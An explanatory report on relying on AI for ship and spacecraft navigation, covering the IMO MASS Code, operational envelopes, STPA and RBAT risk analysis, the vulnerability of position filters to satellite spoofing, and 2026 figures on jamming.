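# Relying on AI for navigation at sea and in space: safety assurance, failure modes and trust

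## What AI navigation does, and why remoteness makes it harder to rely on

Autonomous navigation is the use of software to work out where a craft is, what surrounds it and how it should move, without a person making each decision. As of 2026, merchant ships, ferries, satellites, planetary landers and Mars rovers all use some form of it. By the usual definition, an autonomous navigation system works without human intervention under specified conditions. These conditions matter because a system that handles a sheltered ferry crossing may be unfit for the North Atlantic in winter.

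Much of what companies sell as "AI navigation" is conventional automation, which follows rules that engineers wrote and other engineers can read. Developers instead train machine-learned components on labelled examples or by trial and error in a simulator, and no one writes down the resulting rules. Most working systems combine the two.

Shipowners want AI navigation because crews are ageing and hard to replace, and because they hope it will reduce accidents. The Nippon Foundation (2026), a Japanese charity that funds ship automation, attributes about 80% of marine accidents to human error. That figure leaves out the accidents that crews prevented, so it can't be used to judge how safe a ship would be without a crew. In space the motive is mostly distance, because nobody on Earth can steer a vehicle on Mars in real time.

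### The navigation chain

Vandi Verma, a roboticist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), divides navigation into perception, localization, and planning and control, as quoted in NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars*. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, divides it into voyage planning, situational awareness, collision and grounding avoidance, and route execution and monitoring in its *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*. Dividing navigation slightly more finely, into five steps, makes it easier to see which parts are learned.

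**Sensing.** A ship carries radar, cameras, a depth sounder and a receiver for the identity and course that other ships broadcast by radio. It also carries a receiver for global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as GPS and Galileo. GNSS satellites transmit precisely timed signals, and a receiver that picks up at least four satellites can compute its position from the arrival times. A rover uses stereo cameras and motion sensors instead. Sensing relies almost entirely on conventional hardware.

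**State estimate.** Software then merges the readings into a best current reckoning of position, speed and attitude (the direction in which the craft points). The standard tool, the Kalman filter, dates from 1960. It predicts where the craft should be by now, compares the prediction with a new measurement, and corrects:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

In the simplest case, K is the prediction's error variance divided by the sum of the prediction's and the satellite fix's error variances. For example, if the prediction has a typical error of 30 metres and the fix has one of 10 metres, K is 900 / (900 + 100), or 0.9, and the estimate moves nine-tenths of the way from the prediction to the fix. None of this involves machine learning. Mars has no GNSS, so the Perseverance rover tracks its own movement by comparing successive camera images. *Tracks Along the Longest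 Drive on Another World* (Verma, 2026) describes a recent addition that locates the rover on the map at the end of a drive by comparing ground images with orbital ones.

**Recognition of objects and terrain.** Hand-written rules cope badly with the variety of boats, buoys and wave crests, and recognition is where machine learning has advanced furthest at sea. Orca AI's SeaPod, a unit mounted above a ship's bridge, combines day and thermal cameras. Orca AI says it identifies and classifies objects and estimates their distance in real time. The Perseverance rover can detect many hazards from geometry alone. Its AutoNav software builds a three-dimensional map of the ground and can treat a rock as a hazard because it is too tall to drive over, without identifying it as a rock.

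**Choice of manoeuvre.** The mixture of methods varies most between products here. In its July 2026 report to the US communications regulator, SpaceX (2026) says its Starlink satellites manoeuvre when the estimated probability of collision exceeds 3 in 10 million, with some further criteria for miss distance. Perseverance's AutoNav plots a path between waypoints sent from Earth, and in December 2025 a generative AI model proposed those waypoints for two drives.

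**Execution.** An autopilot or attitude controller measures the gap between the commanded and actual motion, corrects it, and repeats. Engineers have built such loops for a century, and learned versions are now appearing in orbit. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) cites a University of Würzburg demonstration in which a neural network, trained by trial and error in simulation, controlled a satellite's attitude. Such networks are usually small, with two to six hidden layers. Once trained, they typically give the same output for the same input, but their output for an untested input can still be hard to predict.

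An error at one step in the chain carries through to the steps after it. A rudder that responds perfectly will still carry out a turn computed from a false position. Each manoeuvre also changes what the sensors pick up next, so a small mistake can grow. Being told that a product "uses AI" is therefore of little use to a buyer who doesn't also know which step the learned part performs and what checks its output.

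### Who makes the decision

IMO once sorted ships into four degrees of autonomy: automated processes and decision support with seafarers aboard, remote control with seafarers aboard, remote control without them, and full autonomy. It devised the scale to review how existing conventions would apply to such ships. West P&I's *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)*, a notice from a marine insurer, describes the confusion that followed when paperwork for ordinary ships began to include a question about their "degree of autonomy". A single label also fits a ship poorly because the same vessel may follow a route that a person planned, avoid traffic automatically and dock by hand. The newer code therefore treats each function separately, as Shipping Australia (2026) explains. For any one function, it is useful to distinguish four arrangements.

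*Advice to a crew* leaves every action to people. On a ship's bridge, Orca AI's system displays what it has detected, and the officer of the watch decides what to do. An uncrewed spacecraft has no crew to advise, but AI can advise its planners on the ground. For Perseverance's December 2025 drives of 210 and 246 metres, Anthropic's Claude models laid out the waypoints using the images and slope data that human planners use. Kuthunur, in *NASA's Perseverance Mars rover completes its 1st drive planned by AI*, reports that JPL's team then ran the commands through a detailed digital replica of the rover before sending them.

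In *supervised autonomy*, the software acts while a person watches and can take over. The Japanese ferry *Olympia Dream Seto* adjusts its own course, steering and propulsion under defined conditions, while an experienced crew stays aboard and can override it manually, according to The Nippon Foundation's *World's First Fully Autonomous Passenger Ferry to Start Commercial Service in Japan*. SpaceX's Crew Dragon capsule similarly docks itself with the International Space Station, with astronauts able to intervene.

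In *remote operation*, a person controls the vehicle from somewhere else. Soviet drivers on Earth steered the Lunokhod rovers across the Moon by television in the early 1970s. They could do this because a radio signal takes only about 1.3 seconds each way. Merchant ships in regular service that people steer entirely from land are harder to find. Japan's shore centres come closest, but they take over only parts of the job, such as route planning and engine monitoring.

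Under *unsupervised autonomy*, nobody can intervene before the system's decisions have consequences. A rover partway through a drive on Mars and a lander during its descent both operate this way. Merchant shipping has no established example, and Torsten Pedersen, who manages ships for the French container line CMA CGM, doubts that he will live to see one outside trials. He argues in The Maritime Executive's *AI Navigation's Advocates Put a Premium on Human Skill* that no owner would want a vessel stranded in mid-Pacific with no crew aboard.

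### What is in service in 2026

Advisory systems are the most widespread at sea. In Computer Weekly's *Lloyds Register evaluates AI-based nautical navigation*, Orca AI's co-founder claims that more than 1,200 vessels use its system, though this is the vendor's own count. Seaspan, Pedersen's former employer, went from limited trials to 100 ships. Lloyd's Register, which inspects ships against technical standards, put an assessor aboard a feeder container ship for an 828-nautical-mile voyage from Gioia Tauro in Italy to Malta via Montenegro. The route included the crowded Strait of Messina. Lloyd's Register compared the system's detections with established navigation references and collected the crew's opinions. Computer Weekly reports how Lloyd's Register measured accuracy but gives no scores, and a single voyage would meet few of the conditions that matter most.

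Japan has gone beyond using AI only to give advice. The Nippon Foundation launched its MEGURI 2040 programme in 2020, and the transport ministry approved four ships for autonomous operation between December 2025 and March 2026. One of them, *Genbu*, is new, and the other three are existing ships with autonomous navigation equipment added.

| Ship | Type | Gross tonnage and length | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
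| *Olympia Dream Seto* | Passenger and car ferry | 942; 65.56 m | Shin-Okayama to Shodoshima |
| *Genbu* | Container ship | 5,689; 134.9 m | Kobe to Tokyo, with calls between |
| *Hokuren Maru No. 2* | Roll-on/roll-off cargo ship | 11,413; 173.8 m | Kushiro to Hitachi |
| *Mikage* | Container ship | 749; 65 m | Kobe to Nagoya |

Two shore centres, one fixed and one in a trailer, monitor the ships by satellite. On 27 March 2026 the fixed centre supported *Genbu* at a Tokyo pier and the ferry in the Seto Inland Sea at the same time, according to *Taking the Lead in Autonomous Navigation*, a nippon.com report.

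The programme's backers describe the ships as "Level 4", meaning that they can navigate without human intervention in a designated area under certain conditions. The Nippon Foundation borrowed that scale from cars for convenience, as it notes in *World's 1st Simultaneous Monitoring and Support for Multiple Autonomous Vessels* (2026). The label describes what the software can do, and a Level 4 ship may still have people on the bridge, as the ferry does. The programme's goal for 2040 is also loosely defined. The foundation has described it both as autonomous navigation for half of domestic shipping and as a coastal fleet half of which is crewless, which is much harder to achieve.

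Automatic navigation is older and more routine in space than at sea. According to Universe Today's *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone*, Perseverance had driven 45.22 kilometres by 11 October 2026, a record for another world, and had used AutoNav for about 90% of that distance, compared with about 5% for the earlier rovers Spirit and Opportunity. Landers have to navigate automatically. During its descent in 2021, Perseverance compared camera images with a stored map and steered away from dangerous ground. Starlink satellites made 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres in the six months to May 2026, by SpaceX's count, and few other operators have to publish such a count.

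### What the open sea and space have in common

Remoteness means that help and advice arrive late or not at all. Mars is on average 225 million kilometres away, so a radio signal takes about twelve and a half minutes each way, and no engineering will shorten that delay. A ship's satellite link is quick when it works, but weather, equipment faults or congestion can interrupt it. At an assumed 15 knots, a ship covers two and a half nautical miles during a ten-minute outage, enough to bring it close to a vessel that was distant when the link failed.

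Repair is slow or impossible. A car with a failed sensor can pull over and wait for a truck, but a ship in mid-ocean may be days from a tug, and a technician will probably never reach a satellite. SpaceX uses long-term reliability forecasts to take satellites out of orbit before critical parts fail, and accepts that many of them would have kept working. Perseverance's new position-fixing software runs on a processor that isn't protected against radiation, which can flip bits in its memory, and the team had to solve that problem from Earth, in software.

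Data are scarcest for the most dangerous conditions. Fog, heavy seas, odd lighting and partly failed sensors are rare in records of normal operations, and combinations of them are rarer still. The *Hokuren Maru No. 2* sails a route with thick fog and dense fishing traffic, so its logs are more informative than those of a ship that sails in clear weather, but even they include few hours of the worst conditions. Developers fill the gap with simulation, but a controller that works in a simplified model may fail on real hardware because the model left out some noise, delay or actuator limit. Hobbs and colleagues call this the simulation-to-reality gap. When a laboratory robot fails, its builders can improve the model and try again, but this trial and error is much riskier in space.

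Finally, a warehouse robot can safely stop when in doubt, but a ship or spacecraft in some phases of its journey cannot. A loaded ship needs a long distance to stop and then drifts, which in a narrow strait or near rocks may be worse than carrying on. A satellite in low orbit moves at more than seven kilometres a second whatever its software does, and a lander that has begun its descent will reach the ground. Rovers, by contrast, can usually halt and wait for instructions, which probably helps to explain why engineers have been willing to let them drive so far alone.

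### Where they differ

A ship's navigation software has to follow the COLREG, the 1972 international collision regulations, which were written with human mariners in mind. It also has to behave so that officers on other ships can tell what it is about to do. A Mars lander meets no traffic. Satellites fall between these two cases because other operators' craft cross their paths, and SpaceX complains that some of those operators share neither predicted orbits nor contact details.

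The number of attempts also differs. A ferry repeats its crossing every day with a crew aboard, so its owner can gain experience and extend the software's role in steps. A lander often has one attempt. When Perseverance reached Mars, the descent took about seven minutes and the signal to Earth took about eleven. The rover was already on the ground by the time controllers learned that it had entered the atmosphere, so engineers had to complete all safety assurance before the descent.

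All four MEGURI vessels work in Japanese coastal waters, fairly near ports and rescue services. Their experience is good evidence about navigating in busy traffic, but much weaker for the open ocean, where there are few other ships and help is far away.

### Assurance and calibrated trust

Assurance means establishing justified confidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It includes testing, analysis, inspection and monitoring in operation, and the evidence must apply to that use. Assurance is harder for remote craft because of what Hobbs and colleagues call the "trust gap". Operators will not trust a system that has had too little testing, but they will not let it be tested until they trust it. The crewed ferry shows one way to address this, because people can catch the system's errors while it builds up a record, but there are fewer opportunities to do so with a spacecraft.

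Trust here means how much people rely on the system in practice. It is *calibrated* when their reliance rises and falls with the system's reliability in the current conditions. Suppose a camera system detects 99% of nearby vessels in clear daylight and 80% in fog, on a route with fog for 5% of the time. If traffic is equally dense in both, the system detects about 98% of vessels on average, but knowing that average is not enough to calibrate trust. An officer who relies on it in fog expects the system to miss one vessel in fifty, when it will miss one in five. An officer who ignores the system in clear weather after a bad night in fog loses a useful check on their own lookout.

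Anyone deciding whether to rely on AI to navigate a particular craft therefore needs to know whether the evidence justifies the required reliance, given the task, the conditions and how much human help is within reach. They also need to know what will limit the damage when the system is wrong.

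## Setting the limits within which the system may be relied on

Nobody can judge whether a navigation system is reliable enough until its owner has written down what people will rely on it to do, and where. For ships, the most detailed guide to this task is the MASS Code. IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted it in May 2026 and invited governments to put it into effect from 1 July. The Code is voluntary. It uses "should" almost throughout, and no treaty requires countries to follow it.

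The Code covers cargo ships that fall under chapter I of SOLAS, the main international treaty on ship safety. It excludes warships, high-speed cargo craft and all passenger ships, so it doesn't cover the Japanese ferry *Olympia Dream Seto*. Chapter I normally applies only to international voyages. Japan's three autonomous cargo ships sail between Japanese ports, so they are outside the Code too unless Japan chooses to apply it. Even for an eligible ship, the Code applies only when the flag state (the country where the ship is registered) decides that following the existing rules would be impracticable or insufficient.

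The Code applies to a function, such as keeping a lookout, when technology augments or replaces what the crew would otherwise do, even if a crew is aboard to do everything else. Heavy automation alone doesn't bring a ship under the Code.

### From the concept of operations to the contingency plan

The owner or builder starts with a *concept of operations*, a document that describes the ship, its voyages and how tasks are divided between people and software. Flag-state officials use it as the reference at every later step of approval. Under the Code, the owner should re-evaluate it whenever the hardware, software, operation or management changes. That presumably includes retraining a learned component, since a retrained model may respond differently to the same input.

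The central part of this document is the *operational envelope*, the capabilities and limits within which the whole ship can operate safely. The envelope should cover the sailing area, traffic, radio coverage, weather and the division of work between people and software. IMO suggests limits on wind, sea state, visibility and water depth. Its sample traffic limit is no more than "X" ships within six nautical miles, and each applicant has to propose and defend a value for X. Limits are most useful when the ship can measure them, so "visibility of at least two nautical miles" is better than "not in fog", which the officer and the software would have to guess how to apply.

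Each system aboard has its own *operational design domain*, the range of conditions in which it works as intended. A camera may leave its domain in fog that barely affects the radar. Under the Code, a system should be able to detect whether it is still within its domain. This is fairly easy when the limits concern wind or visibility, which instruments can measure. A learned recogniser will find it much harder to detect that a type of vessel was missing from its training data.

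If one system leaves its domain but the ship can still stay within its envelope, the ship is in a *degraded state* and may carry on. If the ship can't stay within its envelope, it should enter a *fallback state*, which its designers have defined, assessed and made testable in advance. If the fallback state can't handle the situation, the people in charge activate a *contingency plan*. A ship that is outside its envelope and has not reached a fallback state is in what IMO calls an *unsafe state*.

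The entries below are illustrative assumptions for a 130-metre container ship on a coastal route, with software navigating and an officer supervising on the bridge.

| Term | Entry for the example ship |
|---|---|
| Concept of operations | Carries containers between two ports; software steers and avoids traffic; an officer supervises and can take over |
| Operational envelope | Wind up to 35 knots; any visibility while satellite positioning works; at least two nautical miles of visibility without it |
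| Operational design domain of the camera system | Visibility of at least one nautical mile |
| Degraded state | Fog blinds the cameras and the ship continues on radar, or satellite positioning fails in clear weather and the officer fixes the position from landmarks |
| Fallback state | Ship turns offshore on a preset compass heading at six knots and avoids traffic by radar |
| Contingency plan | Officer anchors if the depth allows, warns nearby ships and calls the coastguard |

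The operating envelope must account for fog and loss of satellite positioning occurring at the same time. The ship can continue in either condition alone, but the combination takes it outside the envelope, and separate limits for visibility and positioning would not have covered this case. The fallback state uses only the compass and radar because it must work without the satellite signal.

IMO's use of "fallback state" is not fully consistent. Chapter 8 of the Code reserves the term for a ship that has left its envelope, but chapter 9 applies it to a system that keeps working at reduced performance, which is closer to a degraded state. Anyone reading a ship's approval papers should check which meaning the writer intended.

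### Finding unsafe actions with STPA and RBAT

Under the Code, these limits should be based on a risk assessment. IMO lets the applicant and the flag state choose the method, and a footnote mentions several, including STPA and RBAT.

Engineers traditionally list a system's parts, ask how each could break, and trace the effects. This works well for a pump or a steering motor, but it can miss accidents in which every part works as specified and the combination is still dangerous. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is designed to find these accidents as well as those caused by broken parts. The handbook she and John Thomas published in 2018 sets out four steps.

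The analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. For the example ship, one loss is a grounding, and the hazard is coming too close to shallow water. They then draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands and what information comes back. On this ship, the officer supervises the navigation software, which commands the autopilot and engine. The satellite receiver, radar, compass, speed log and depth sounder supply the information.

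In the third step, the analysts use STPA's four categories to ask how each command could be unsafe. Suppose the example ship has just lost satellite positioning in fog.

| Type of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller omits a needed command | The software keeps following the planned track when it should turn offshore |
| The controller gives a harmful command | The software makes the next planned turn from a wrong position and heads for a shoal |
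| The controller gives a command at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The software turns offshore only after the ship has drifted too close to the shoal |
| The controller stops a command too soon or continues it too long | The software abandons the offshore heading as soon as a single, possibly false, satellite fix arrives |

The fourth step is to work out why each unsafe action might happen. In the first row, when fixes stop arriving, the state estimate keeps moving forward on predicted speed and heading, as designed, and the chart display still shows the ship on its planned line. If the software underestimates how quickly its position error is growing, no alarm sounds, and in fog the officer can't see that the coast is not where the chart display implies. The ship then drifts towards the shoal even though nothing has failed except the signal.

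A safeguard may have only minutes to act. If a shoal runs alongside the track half a nautical mile away, and an unmeasured current pushes the ship towards it at 1.5 knots, the ship will reach the shoal in 20 minutes. If turning clear takes up to eight minutes, the software has 12 minutes to detect the problem and begin the turn. Slowing down, a normal response to fog, gives the ship more time to avoid traffic, but the current still carries it towards the shoal at the same rate.

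Each unsafe action can then become a requirement. The software must assume the strongest plausible current when it estimates its position error, and start the fallback well within 12 minutes. It must not make a planned turn unless a second source, such as the radar distance to a charted headland, agrees with its estimated position. It must wait for several consistent fixes and the officer's confirmation before it resumes the track. Engineers can test these requirements by cutting off the satellite signal, first in a simulator and then at sea with a crew ready to intervene.

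STPA is good at finding such scenarios, but it doesn't rank them or show when the safeguards are sufficient. RBAT, the Risk-Based Assessment Tool, is more useful for that. DNV, a classification society (a body that sets technical standards for ships and inspects them), developed it for the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA). Its users list the ship's functions and record who or what performs and supervises each one. They then identify what could go wrong and rate the risk by combining the severity of the worst outcome with the effectiveness of the remaining safeguards. This avoids estimating how often new software will fail, a figure that nobody has, but the ratings still depend on expert judgement.

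For the example ship, the assessors might count the radar cross-check, the officer and the offshore fallback as three safeguards, but they should then check whether these are independent. If the officer's chart display takes its position from the same estimate as the navigation software, the officer may see the same error. IMO covers this problem in the Code with a provision on foreseeable events that affect several systems at once. In such cases, mitigation should consist mainly of independent layers, and their number should be in proportion to the risk.

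The two methods cover each other's main weakness when used together. Neither helps with a hazard that the analysts fail to imagine, so the choice of analysts matters at least as much as the choice of method. For this ship, the analysts should include someone who has navigated that coast in fog.

### Approval in five steps

The applicant takes this analysis to the flag state, and the Code divides the approval process into five steps:

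1. **Preliminary design development.** The applicant submits the concept of operations, an early risk assessment and a draft of what the ship will have to demonstrate.
2. **Preliminary design approval.** The applicant adds a full risk assessment, a test plan and a list of any rules from which the ship will deviate. A further document allocates tasks between people and software in normal, abnormal and emergency situations.
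3. **Testing and simulation.** The tests should cover unexpected inputs, faults and entry into fallback states. Simulation can support full-scale tests but should not replace them.
4. **Final approval.** The applicant summarises the evidence that the ship is equivalent to a conventional one, and proposes inspections and operating restrictions.
5. **Operation.** The flag state can attach conditions. If the approved concept changes, the applicant repeats the affected part of the risk assessment.

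The steps may overlap. Some changes could reopen the approval. IMO gives the example of a remote operations centre whose staff are approved to control one ship and then take on a second.

During the third step, the flag state can issue provisional certificates, which allow a ship to begin operating before its full-scale tests. The individual systems must already have passed their own tests, and the flag state must have accepted any simulation results. The certificates apply only for a stated period and area, and the ship should have extra safeguards during the tests. For instance, the owner might keep a full crew aboard a ship that it eventually intends to run with fewer people. According to IMO's report of the session, it was still uncertain during the debate before adoption whether the flag state or the coastal state should issue these certificates. The adopted text gives the job to the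 "Administration", which in SOLAS means the flag state, and the passage on provisional certificates gives the coastal state no role.

The final certificate comes with a MASS Record, which lists the ship's operating limits, the conditions for entering each fallback state, the authorised deviations from other rules and the approved remote centres. An insurer or charterer who wants to know what a ship's autonomy covers should ask for this record before looking at the vendor's accuracy figures.

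### A level of safety "expected of a conventional ship"

The Code's safety target is the level of safety, security and environmental protection "expected of a conventional ship", so an owner can't justify a lower standard on the grounds that the technology is new. A regulator following the Code also has no basis for demanding that an autonomous ship never have an accident. The Code gives autonomous ships no privileges over other traffic.

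It leaves much else undecided, including which conventional ship to use for comparison. A new, well-run container ship and a poorly maintained 25-year-old one are both conventional. "Expected" could refer to the accident record of such ships or to the performance that the rules require of them, and the two differ because crews sometimes break the rules. The approval process builds on older IMO guidelines for accepting alternatives to prescriptive rules, so in practice a flag state may compare functions one at a time. It could ask, for example, whether cameras and radar together perform as well as the required lookout.

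Whether a crewless ship is as safe as a conventional one can depend on which harms are measured. Suppose that 1,000 years of operation by conventional ships produce ten groundings and two crew deaths, and that a crewless design would produce fifteen groundings and no crew deaths. The crewless design is safer for crews but worse for ships and coastlines. The Code requires the risk assessment to address people, the environment and the ship itself, so a strict regulator could insist that the design match a conventional ship on each. A more lenient regulator could accept more groundings in return for fewer deaths, because the Code has no rule for weighing one kind of harm against another. Nor does the Code's definition of "intolerable risk" settle the matter, since it covers any risk that is neither negligible nor tolerable, without further criteria.

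The flag state therefore makes most of the substantive decisions. It agrees the evaluation criteria with the applicant and can waive chapters in the part of the Code that deals with specific functions, including navigation. It can also let a classification society issue the certificate. When a ship changes flag, its certificate lapses and the new flag state has to satisfy itself that the ship qualifies for another, so two governments could reach different conclusions about the same ship. Flag states will also vary in how well they review applications. According to IMO's report, delegates warned that many developing countries lack the expertise to oversee such ships. Even with a competent flag state, the applicant has the separate and harder problem of proving that the ship meets the target.

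A flag state's approval may not satisfy the countries whose waters the ship enters. Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, analyses a late draft of the Code and warns that an autonomous ship might unintentionally gather information or interfere with communications. A coastal state might then deny that the ship's passage was "innocent", which the law of the sea requires for crossing territorial waters without permission. This objection seems weak, because the relevant treaty clauses concern acts "aimed at" spying or interference, and ordinary ships also carry radar and cameras. Friedman also sees a contradiction between the definition of an autonomous ship and the requirement for human oversight. But the definition is narrow enough to allow oversight, because a function can run without intervention under specified conditions while a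 person remains able to step in. In practice, many operational envelopes will still have to include people.

### Whether the Code can become mandatory by 2032

IMO wants to replace the voluntary Code with a binding one. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) schedules work on the binding version in 2028, adoption by 1 July 2030 and entry into force on 1 January 2032. In the meantime, an *experience-building phase* is supposed to show how the voluntary Code works in practice. The U.S. Coast Guard expects governments to submit data on its use, which IMO will analyse to find where the Code needs amendment.

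IMO reports that several delegations thought 2032 unrealistic and proposed 2036. The four-year gap probably reflects the SOLAS amendment cycle. Amendments normally enter into force every four years, so missing the mid-2030 deadline would usually mean waiting for the next date. The working group conceded that 2032 was ambitious but kept 2030 as its target for adoption, and accepted that it may have to revisit the date.

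The sceptics have a good case. The committee agreed to an experience-building phase, but the working group ran out of time to discuss how it would operate. The committee next meets from 14 to 18 December 2026, according to IMO's *Meeting Summaries and Schedule*, so as of early October it has made no further decision. The working group's draft agenda for that meeting includes a framework for the phase, a reporting template and specifications for a shared database. If all of that goes well, governments will have about a year to collect data before 2028. Few ships are likely to be operating under the Code by then, and governments would learn little about rare failures from a year of their reports.

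IMO could still meet its 2030 target for the binding code with little evidence. DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026) points out that governments can adopt the code before finishing the experience-building phase. Some delegates had already objected that the target should not take precedence over the quality of the rules. Shipping Australia describes the phase as a stress test of a code whose real-world performance is still unknown. The test will be useful only if owners also report near misses and abandoned trials, which they have commercial reasons to withhold.

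### Spacecraft

Spacecraft engineers also write down limits and fallback states, but they have no equivalent of the MASS Code. On a government mission, the space agency usually sets the requirements and decides whether the design meets them. NASA applies stricter development rules to software when lives or a major mission depend on it. European space standards define four levels of onboard autonomy, from carrying out commands under real-time ground control to replanning on board to meet a goal.

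The limits depend heavily on the phase of the mission. During the cruise to Mars, a spacecraft with a serious fault can usually enter "safe mode", in which it secures its power supply, keeps an antenna available for contact with Earth and waits. A lander can't do this during its descent, so the software has to continue with whatever sensors and thrusters still work. The phase also matters at sea, where a fallback that is safe in open water may be dangerous in a harbour entrance. Under the Code, a ship's approval record describes its modes of operation for each phase of the voyage.

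Spacecraft teams have long relied on two methods of fault analysis. One starts with the failure of each part and follows the effects forward, and the other starts with the loss of the mission and works back to possible causes. Both can miss unsafe behaviour by software that works as specified. NASA's Mars Polar Lander disappeared during its descent in 1999. The investigators thought the most likely cause was a brief false signal from the landing-leg sensors as the legs unfolded. The software would have mistaken the signal for touchdown and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. In STPA, this would be a correct command given at the wrong time.

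On commercial missions, often nobody outside the company and its customers specifically approves the onboard autonomy. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty obliges governments to authorise and continually supervise their companies' activities in space, but it does not require them to examine navigation software. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses launches and re-entries, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses radio use, and a third agency licenses private imaging of the Earth. The FCC comes closest to reviewing navigation in orbit, because it asks applicants how they will avoid collisions and limit debris. These arrangements have been under revision since August 2025, when President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose a process for authorising activities that the existing licences don't cover. France and the United Kingdom review satellite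 operators more directly, through national licensing laws.

Government agencies scrutinize a system most closely when its failure could harm someone else. The FAA has detailed requirements for the automatic systems that destroy a rocket if it strays off course, and NASA reviews any commercial capsule before it may approach the International Space Station. Agencies scrutinize a private lander heading for an empty part of the Moon far less. A customer who puts an instrument aboard has to ask the company for its fault analysis and its limits for each phase of flight, preferably before signing the contract.

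## When the system is wrong about where it is

Nearly every limit and fallback in a ship's approval papers depends on the software's state estimate. Errors in that estimate are hard to notice on board because the chart display looks the same as when the estimate is correct. In the best-documented failures, the software's prediction conflicted with its sensor readings, and the software resolved the conflict incorrectly.

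### How a filter accepts and rejects readings

A Kalman filter predicts with a *motion model*, which for a ship can be as simple as the last position plus speed multiplied by time. It then corrects the prediction by a fraction of the difference between that prediction and the new reading. That fraction, the K in the filter's equation, is called the gain.

Sensors sometimes give absurd readings, so engineers usually add a *plausibility gate*. If a reading differs from the software's prediction by more than a set limit, the software discards the reading and continues from the prediction. Insurance Journal's *Ship Clusters and Speeding Tankers Point to Hormuz Jamming* (2026) describes a tanker, the *Asprouda*, that reported a speed of 102.2 knots off Jebel Ali, although such tankers can reach about 16 knots. A gate would easily catch an error that large, but it can still accept a false reading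 that drifts slowly, and it can reject a true reading that jumps.

To see how a slow drift gets through, assume that a ship's filter receives one satellite fix a second, with a gain of 0.2 and a gate of 30 metres. Its motion model is otherwise perfect. A counterfeit signal starts at the ship's true position and then slides sideways at one metre a second. Each update removes a fifth of the mismatch, and the false signal adds another metre before the next one:

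next mismatch = 0.8 × current mismatch + 1 metre

The mismatch stops growing when a fifth of it equals one metre, which happens at five metres.

| Time since the drift began | Error in the false signal | Mismatch at the gate | Error in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1 m | 1 m | 0.2 m |
| 10 seconds | 10 m | 4.5 m | 6.4 m |
| 1 minute | 60 m | 5 m | 56 m |
| 30 minutes | 1,800 m | 5 m | 1,796 m |

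After half an hour, the ship is about 1,800 metres (nearly a nautical mile) from its displayed position, and the filter has not rejected any readings. The steady mismatch equals the drift per update divided by the gain, so this gate would miss any drift slower than six metres a second (almost 12 knots).

Changing the settings doesn't solve the problem. A gate narrower than five metres would catch this drift, but if genuine fixes have a typical error of 10 metres, it would also reject more than half of them. With the gain lowered to 0.02, the mismatch would pass 30 metres after 46 seconds, but an unmeasured current of 1.5 knots would have almost the same effect on genuine fixes, and the filter would start rejecting them after about 75 seconds. A more advanced filter, which estimates the current as well as the position, could treat the false drift as a two-knot current, correct for it, and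 bring the mismatch close to zero.

The system can also make the opposite error and reject a true reading after an outage. If the satellite signal disappears for ten minutes, the same 1.5-knot current carries the ship about 460 metres from its predicted position. When the genuine signal returns, a fixed 30-metre gate rejects it. It also rejects every later fix, because the gap keeps growing.

Engineers therefore usually let the gate widen with the filter's estimate of its error. If the prediction has a typical error of 30 metres and the fix has one of 10, the typical mismatch is the square root of 900 + 100, or about 32 metres, and a gate set at three times that accepts mismatches of up to about 95 metres. The gate widens further as an outage goes on. This works only if the filter's error estimate is realistic. An attacker can also exploit it by jamming the signal until the gate is wide,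 then sending a false one.

### Jamming and spoofing in 2025 and 2026

Satellite signals are very faint when they reach Earth, so a modest transmitter can drown them out (jamming) or replace them with false ones (spoofing). Armed forces do both to throw drones and missiles off course, and merchant ships nearby lose their positions too.

Crews in the Red Sea reported interference lasting several hours on 9 May 2025, according to India Seatrade News. By that September, reports to the European naval centre MSCIO (2025) had been falling for three weeks, but it told ships' masters not to trust the low numbers. One lost signal in a small area could still endanger a ship. In the Baltic, interference has been a problem since Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Hunt (2026), in *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming*, quotes an analyst who calls it "endemic" there, but gives no count of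 ships. Interference also occurs outside war zones. HEXBIRD's *GPS interference over the southern North Sea, 9 November 2026* (2026) found that about 80 aircraft lost GPS within 19 minutes and traced the source to sea level north of the Dutch island of Texel, although a widely used daily map of interference showed nothing unusual.

The largest numbers come from the Gulf and the Strait of Hormuz after the war with Iran began on 28 February 2026. Windward and Lloyd's List Intelligence, which analyse ship-tracking data, published most of the early counts. Windward's *GPS Jamming Rises 55% in a Week in the Middle East Gulf* and *Top Geopolitical Risks Q1 2026* (2026) give further figures. PortNews' *Danish university researcher urges seafarers to learn navigation without GPS* (2026) reports Windward's third-quarter figures. The National's *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran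 steps up jamming* (2026) quotes a witness at a British parliamentary hearing.

| Who counted | Period in 2026 | Area | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windward, in Hunt | 28 February | Gulf and Omani waters | More than 1,100 ships |
| Lloyd's List | 28 February | Gulf and Gulf of Oman | 276 cargo ships |
| Lloyd's List | 28 February to 3 March | Gulf and Gulf of Oman | 655 cargo ships, 1,735 events |
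| Windward | 7 March | Gulf and Gulf of Oman | More than 1,650 ships |
| Windward | January to March | Worldwide | 978,000 events, 98% in the Gulf |
| Hearing witness, in The National | June | Strait of Hormuz | 970 ships a day |
| Windward, in PortNews | July to September | Worldwide | 5,131 incidents a day, 124,235 ships |

These figures don't form a single series. Windward's total for the first day is four times that of Lloyd's List, probably because the two firms covered different types of ship and defined the area differently. Windward's first-quarter total averages nearly 11,000 events a day, twice its later daily rate, but it's unclear whether an "event" in one report means the same as an "incident" in the other.

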